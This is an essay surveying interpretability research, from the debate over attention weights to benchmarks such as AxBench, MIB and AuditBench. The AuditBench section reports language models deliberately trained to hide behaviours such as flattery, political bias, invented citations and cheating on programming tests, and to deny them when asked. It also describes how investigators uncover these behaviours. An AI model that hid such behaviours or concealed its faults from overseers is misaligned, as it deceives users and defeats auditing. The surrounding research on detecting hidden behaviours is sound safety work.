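In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, which normally computes them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete alternative models and tested only on datasets where attention improved performance. They still found alternative weights, but these differed less from the originals.

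In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed that both sides were right, but about different tasks. They trained models with every attention weight fixed at the same value and compared them with normal models.

| Model's task | Accuracy with normal attention | Change with equal weights, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7% | −0.8 |
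| Sorting news by topic (AG News) | 96.4% | −0.1 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7% | −41.8 |
| Answering questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4% | −30.8 |

Translation also became much worse. Vashishth and colleagues argue that when the input is a single text, attention only scales the words up or down, and the rest of the network can learn to do the task without it. When there are two texts, they argue, the weights for one depend on the other, so the weights carry information that the model needs.

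This regularity has a mechanism behind it, and it holds under a condition that anyone can check in advance by counting the texts. But it is weaker evidence about explanations than it seems. In the simplest model for comparing sentences, the second sentence affects the answer only through the attention weights. Fixing the weights stops that sentence from affecting the answer, and accuracy falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. The experiment shows that the model needs attention, but not that the most heavily weighted words caused a particular answer. Jain and Wallace also tested tasks with two texts, and the correlations for their recurrent network were no higher there (0.17 to 0.30 for answering questions and about 0.4 for comparing sentences).

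The condition also concerns the model's task. A person might use attention weights to catch a wrong translation or to find a bias in the training data, but none of these experiments tested whether the weights help with either.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly examined classifiers, whereas current language models generate text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally work better than attention alone.

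### The missing link between methods and tasks

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz argues that the attention dispute follows a common pattern. Researchers introduce a method and demonstrate it in a simple setting, and others then find that it fails certain tests. Further studies use different tests and reach conflicting conclusions, so practitioners still can't tell when the method works. Chaszczewicz finds the same pattern in research on heatmaps for images and on explanations for networks that process graphs, such as molecules.

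In an early test of sensitivity to the model, several methods produced similar-looking heatmaps for a properly trained model and for one trained on random labels. Later work showed that this result depends on the combination of method, model and task, so a method that fails the test isn't necessarily insensitive to the model in general.

A conditional rule for choosing explanation methods failed a small test on graph networks. One group of researchers compared methods on ten real datasets and built a decision tree for choosing a method based on the type of explanation and the measure of quality. When they tried the tree on a new dataset, the best method was one the tree never recommended. A general law would also have to hold on new datasets.

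Chaszczewicz concludes that the field has not linked methods to tasks, and that no method should be trusted to explain models for every purpose. A mathematical guarantee should concern what the task requires. For example, a proof that a method recovers the coefficients of a linear model may be irrelevant to a doctor who uses a complex one. This objection applies to Han and colleagues' test for narrowing the choice of method, which checks how methods perform on simple models. It applies less to their matching of neighbourhoods, because the neighbourhood can be chosen to fit the question a person needs to answer.

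Where no such guarantee exists, Chaszczewicz recommends developing a method for one real application and testing it there. That is safer than relying on a general claim, but it would produce a law only if researchers also described their applications in the same terms, such as the size and kind of change that people ask about.

### What people can still gain

These theorems describe what someone could infer about a model from the attribution alone, not how attributions affect human decisions. A doctor or loan officer also has the case, the prediction and years of experience. A heatmap that doesn't reliably show how a model would respond to a change might still draw a doctor's attention to a shadow on an X-ray. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, participants made more accurate decisions when shown highlighted words, even randomly chosen ones.

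To show that people benefit in this way, a study needs a comparison with AI predictions shown without explanations, which is often missing. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen more accurately when they saw a model's predictions with explanations. The study did not test the predictions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

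The theorems do imply a prediction about how people will perform when the question concerns the model. Participants who see only SHAP weights for a mixture of models like A and B should be unable to say which applicants would benefit from lower utilisation, however much training they get or effort they make. The same participants should do well if asked how far utilisation moved an applicant's estimate from the average. An experiment could ask both questions about the same explanations, and add a group that also sees the model's output for the application with lower utilisation.

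## Benchmarks of interpretability methods for language models

The user study behind each cell is the most expensive part of the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models can often test methods without user studies. If a method picks out the part of a model that represents a concept, a computer can alter that part and check whether the output changes as expected. Several benchmarks now score many methods this way, so they can show whether the methods' rankings hold across tasks when measurement is inexpensive. However, most of these scores evaluate only the method itself and don't measure how much it helps people.

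### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts, such as legal contracts.

A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise a concept in a language model's activations. Sparse autoencoders, which supplied the features in Guo and colleagues' audit, are trained without labels. Steering adds numbers to the activations while the model generates text, to push its output towards a concept.

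The same pattern in a model's activations can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for texts about contracts and (1, 1) for other texts. A simple method called DiffMean subtracts the second average from the first and gets (2, 0). A text with a high first number is then probably about contracts, and adding (2, 0) to the activations should make the model write about contracts.

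### Detecting a concept and producing it

Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 to compare methods on these two tasks, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary requests while a method pushes it towards a concept. A language model grades each answer on whether it expresses the concept, addresses the request and is fluent. The combined score runs from 0 to 2, and an answer that fails completely on any of the three gets 0.

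The ranking of methods changes a great deal between concept detection and steering. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, DiffMean comes first in detection with 0.942 but scores only 0.239 in steering. The probe is almost as good at detection (0.940) but comes last of twelve methods in steering (0.098). Eight methods appear in both lists, and their rankings in the two tasks have a correlation of only 0.29. Most of the disagreement comes from the probe, since the correlation without it is 0.75. A probe may learn a pattern that accompanies a concept but that the model doesn't use to write about it. Such a pattern would be enough for detection but useless for steering.

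Sparse autoencoders did poorly on both tasks, scoring 0.695 in detection and 0.165 in steering. A method that only counts words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914 in detection. In steering, asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894, well above every activation-based method in the original comparison.

Later entries have changed parts of this picture. HyperSteer, a network that generates the numbers to add from a description of the concept, now leads the steering list with 0.917. But that average covers only two of the four combinations of model and layer. On the same two, prompting averages 0.903, so the lead is very small. (The leaderboard labels the steering scores as win rates, which cannot be right because some of them are above 1.)

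Sparse autoencoders have improved more. Filtering the features before use raised their steering score to 0.508 on the larger model, about level with the best trained direction in the original comparison. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and describe the features, and came close to the score of LoRA, a common finetuning method. They call this a partial rebuttal of the original result. The original low score therefore partly reflected how the features were chosen, and anyone tabulating the results would have to decide whether the two procedures belong in the same column.

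### Circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, has two tracks. In circuit localisation, a method has to find a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to perform a task. In causal variable localisation, it has to find where the model stores a particular piece of information.

The tasks are simple enough for small models. In one, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave an apple to someone, and it must fill in "Mary". The others are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track adds a task on facts about cities. The four models range from GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

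To test a circuit, the researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a different input and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no circuit) / (preference of the full model − preference with no circuit)

If the right answer scores higher than the wrong one by 4 units in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 0 in an empty circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that push the model towards wrong answers.

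The benchmark scores faithfulness in two ways. The first is average faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, where higher is better. The second is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, where lower is better. A circuit that outperforms the full model does well on the first score and badly on the second. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using average faithfulness to find what makes a model perform well, and distance from 1 to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

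Three teams submitted eight new circuit methods to a later round of the benchmark. The strongest existing methods were mostly versions of EAP-IG, which estimates how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer. The new methods generally matched or beat these, but no method was best overall. An ensemble of several methods had the best average faithfulness, while a method that discards connections with inconsistent effects did especially well on distance from 1.

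Even for the same task and model, the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. On colour questions with Llama, the method that discards connections had higher average faithfulness than a standard version of EAP-IG (1.22 against 1.05), but its faithfulness was much further from 1 (a distance of 0.45 against 0.14).

Changing the task can also reverse a ranking, but the effect varied by model, so knowing the task would not have been enough to choose a method. On Llama, NAP-IG, a variant that scores whole components instead of connections, had much lower average faithfulness than EAP-IG when the model had to fill in a name (0.42 against 2.08) and much higher on colour questions (1.87 against 1.05). On colour questions with other models, NAP-IG was only slightly ahead with Gemma and was behind with Qwen. Another new method, which traces whole paths through a model, beat EAP-IG on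 the name task with GPT-2 (2.24 against 1.85) but did far worse on the same task with Qwen (0.35 against 1.63).

The variable track has more regular results. For example, to find where a model stores a city's country, researchers copy the candidate feature from the activations for Tokyo into those for Paris, then check whether the model gives Japan as the country without changing its answers about the language. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in the activations to copy. Masking, a simpler method, selects from the raw activation values, and a variant selects from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

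Averaged over the model's layers, DAS did better than masking in 13 of 14 combinations of model and variable. Masking did better on raw numbers than on autoencoder features in all 12 combinations that included both. For Llama, on the three facts about cities, DAS had the expected effect 65% of the time on average, masking 60%, and masking on autoencoder features 56%.

DAS has an advantage, however, because it trains on the same kind of swap the benchmark tests with. A new method that adds a simple nonlinear step to DAS reached 75% on the city facts. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible nonlinear methods may be able to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't use. A higher score could then mean that the method has learnt to compute the variable itself rather than finding it in the model.

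The table has many gaps, even though none of its scores requires a user study. The ensemble has average-faithfulness scores for only 3 of the 11 combinations of task and model. Arad and colleagues suggest that limits on memory, running time or access to hardware may be responsible.

### Finding planted behaviours

Neither benchmark tests whether anyone can use a method's output. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a task similar to the compliance officer's. An investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model that doesn't disclose the problem when asked.

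They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Half learnt the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess its behaviour, using one of two methods.

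The investigator was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them was right. There were 16 attempts for each target and set-up, or 11,648 investigations in total. Chat alone was the baseline, so the results measure how much each tool helped, though only for this investigator.

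Chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, at 58.0%, made the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, with a helper model writing up to 100 varied openings at a time. Two other tools also used a helper model. One made the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%, and the other made it start its answer with given words and reached 51.6%. None of these three tools uses the target's internals.

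Tools that look inside the target model were less useful than those that don't. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target, and steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The more successful tools that look inside included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On targets trained on documents and with the weaker training against confessing, the tools that look inside raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

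A tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool separately by asking a language model whether its output contained strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigations, for three reasons:

- The investigator didn't use the tool enough. When it had raw text completion without the helper model, it never tried it in two thirds of its attempts.
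- Misleading output distracted it. Targets steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.
- It couldn't turn evidence into a hypothesis. For a target that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about code.

This gap resembles the one between what information an explanation contains and what people do with it. It may also help explain why autoencoder features were more useful in Guo and colleagues' audit, where the auditor only had to choose between two known models. An AuditBench investigator has to think of the right hypothesis first.

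### When the best tool changes

A tool's usefulness depended heavily on how the target had learnt its behaviour. Raw text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on targets that had learnt from documents, but only about 31% of the time (inferred from the published averages) on those that had learnt from conversations. On the hardest targets, which had learnt from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

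The pattern makes sense, since a model that learnt something from documents may reveal it when writing documents. But it would be hard to use as a conditional law, because an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour probably doesn't know which training data produced it either.

The kind of behaviour may be a better guide to choosing a tool. One tool, Petri, holds long conversations with the target in advance and summarises the most worrying ones. With these summaries, the investigator detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 with chat alone. When the target withheld information out of concern for animal welfare, the investigator succeeded in only 37 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that Petri helps with behaviours that single questions reveal only occasionally. An auditor could choose a tool according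 to the kind of behaviour they are looking for, although the comparison covers only four models for each behaviour.

After the first results, the researchers found that about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger training against confessing contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been. They retrained the affected target models and repeated the experiments. The two best tools stayed the same, and chat alone succeeded 35.5% of the time, close to the figure of about 37% in Sheshadri and colleagues' earlier account from March 2026.

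Other ways of making such targets may matter more. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that what interpretability tools reveal about models with planted behaviours depends strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) repeated those tests and scored two tools on different measures. For activation oracles, a language model grades how relevant their descriptions are. For the logit lens, which translates activations directly into words, the score is the probability it assigns to relevant words. These scores can show whether each tool works better on one target than on another, but not which tool is better.

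New methods also appear faster than anyone benchmarks them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to bring out hidden behaviours by training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. It does not require knowing what triggers the behaviour, but it has not yet been compared with other auditing methods.

### Behaviours nobody planted

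When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know the correct explanation for it, but real faults may differ from planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects strange behaviours that arose naturally in conversations. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

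A language model then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It either saw only the conversation or could also consult one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. All three kinds had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here, on either of two target models. This held for predictors from three companies and after a night of automated attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools.

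The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which gave the predictor clues. But they seldom stated that one caused the other, which the predictor needed to know. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated this causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This is good evidence that success in one row doesn't guarantee success in another, but it doesn't show that natural behaviours are the reason. The task also changed, from discovering an unknown behaviour to predicting the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded methods that alter the target, because those could run the experiment. They treat the task as a test of explanations, not as useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run the experiment too.

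### The rows side by side

The table below lists the tasks used to test sparse autoencoders, the only method common to all of them. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Scale | Simple baseline | Sparse autoencoder | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Counting words: 0.914 | 0.695 | DiffMean: 0.942 |
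| Steer towards a concept | 0 to 2 | Prompting: 0.894 | 0.165 (0.508 with filtered features, larger model only) | HyperSteer: 0.917 (two of four settings) |
| Locate facts about cities in Llama | Swaps with the expected effect | Masking raw numbers: 60% | 56% | DAS with a nonlinear step: 75% |
| Find a planted behaviour | Successful investigations | Chat alone: 35.5% | Little benefit | Raw text completion with a helper: 58.0% |
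| Predict the effect of an edit | Accuracy of predictions | Conversation alone | No gain | No tool beat the baseline |

A different method performs best in each of the first four rows, though few methods were tested in more than one of them. The most consistent result is that sparse autoencoders never clearly beat the simple baseline on average, but they can help in individual cases. When the investigator had to discover that one AuditBench model was biased against AI regulation, autoencoder features raised its success from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16, and activation oracles raised it to 14 in 16.

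Rankings were fairly stable across models in some rows. In detection, DiffMean, the probe and prompting all scored above 0.9 on both sizes of Gemma, while the sparse autoencoder scored at most 0.76. But in the circuit track, some methods went from near the top to near the bottom when only the model changed. The ranking of sparse autoencoders in steering has changed the most over time, because researchers found better ways to choose the features.

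### Many cells, few tasks

These benchmarks contain far more data than the small human tables described earlier. AuditBench alone has 728 cells, one for each combination of model and set-up, so researchers could hide some of them and test whether the rest predict them, as proposed in 2017. But the task is the same in every row, and only the model changes. Similarly, the 500 concepts in AxBench make its averages precise but don't add a third task. Together, the benchmarks cover five or six tasks, with too few shared methods to estimate what the tasks have in common.

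Scoring is also less exact in AxBench and AuditBench, which use language models as judges, than in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures the model's output directly. AuditBench results also depend on the investigator, which is changing quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as investigators become more capable, which could change the ranking without any change to the tools or targets.

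The rankings may not hold for human investigators. Anthropic earlier had four teams of researchers investigate a model without telling them its hidden objective, and three teams found it. But four teams and one model are far too few to rank tools, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.
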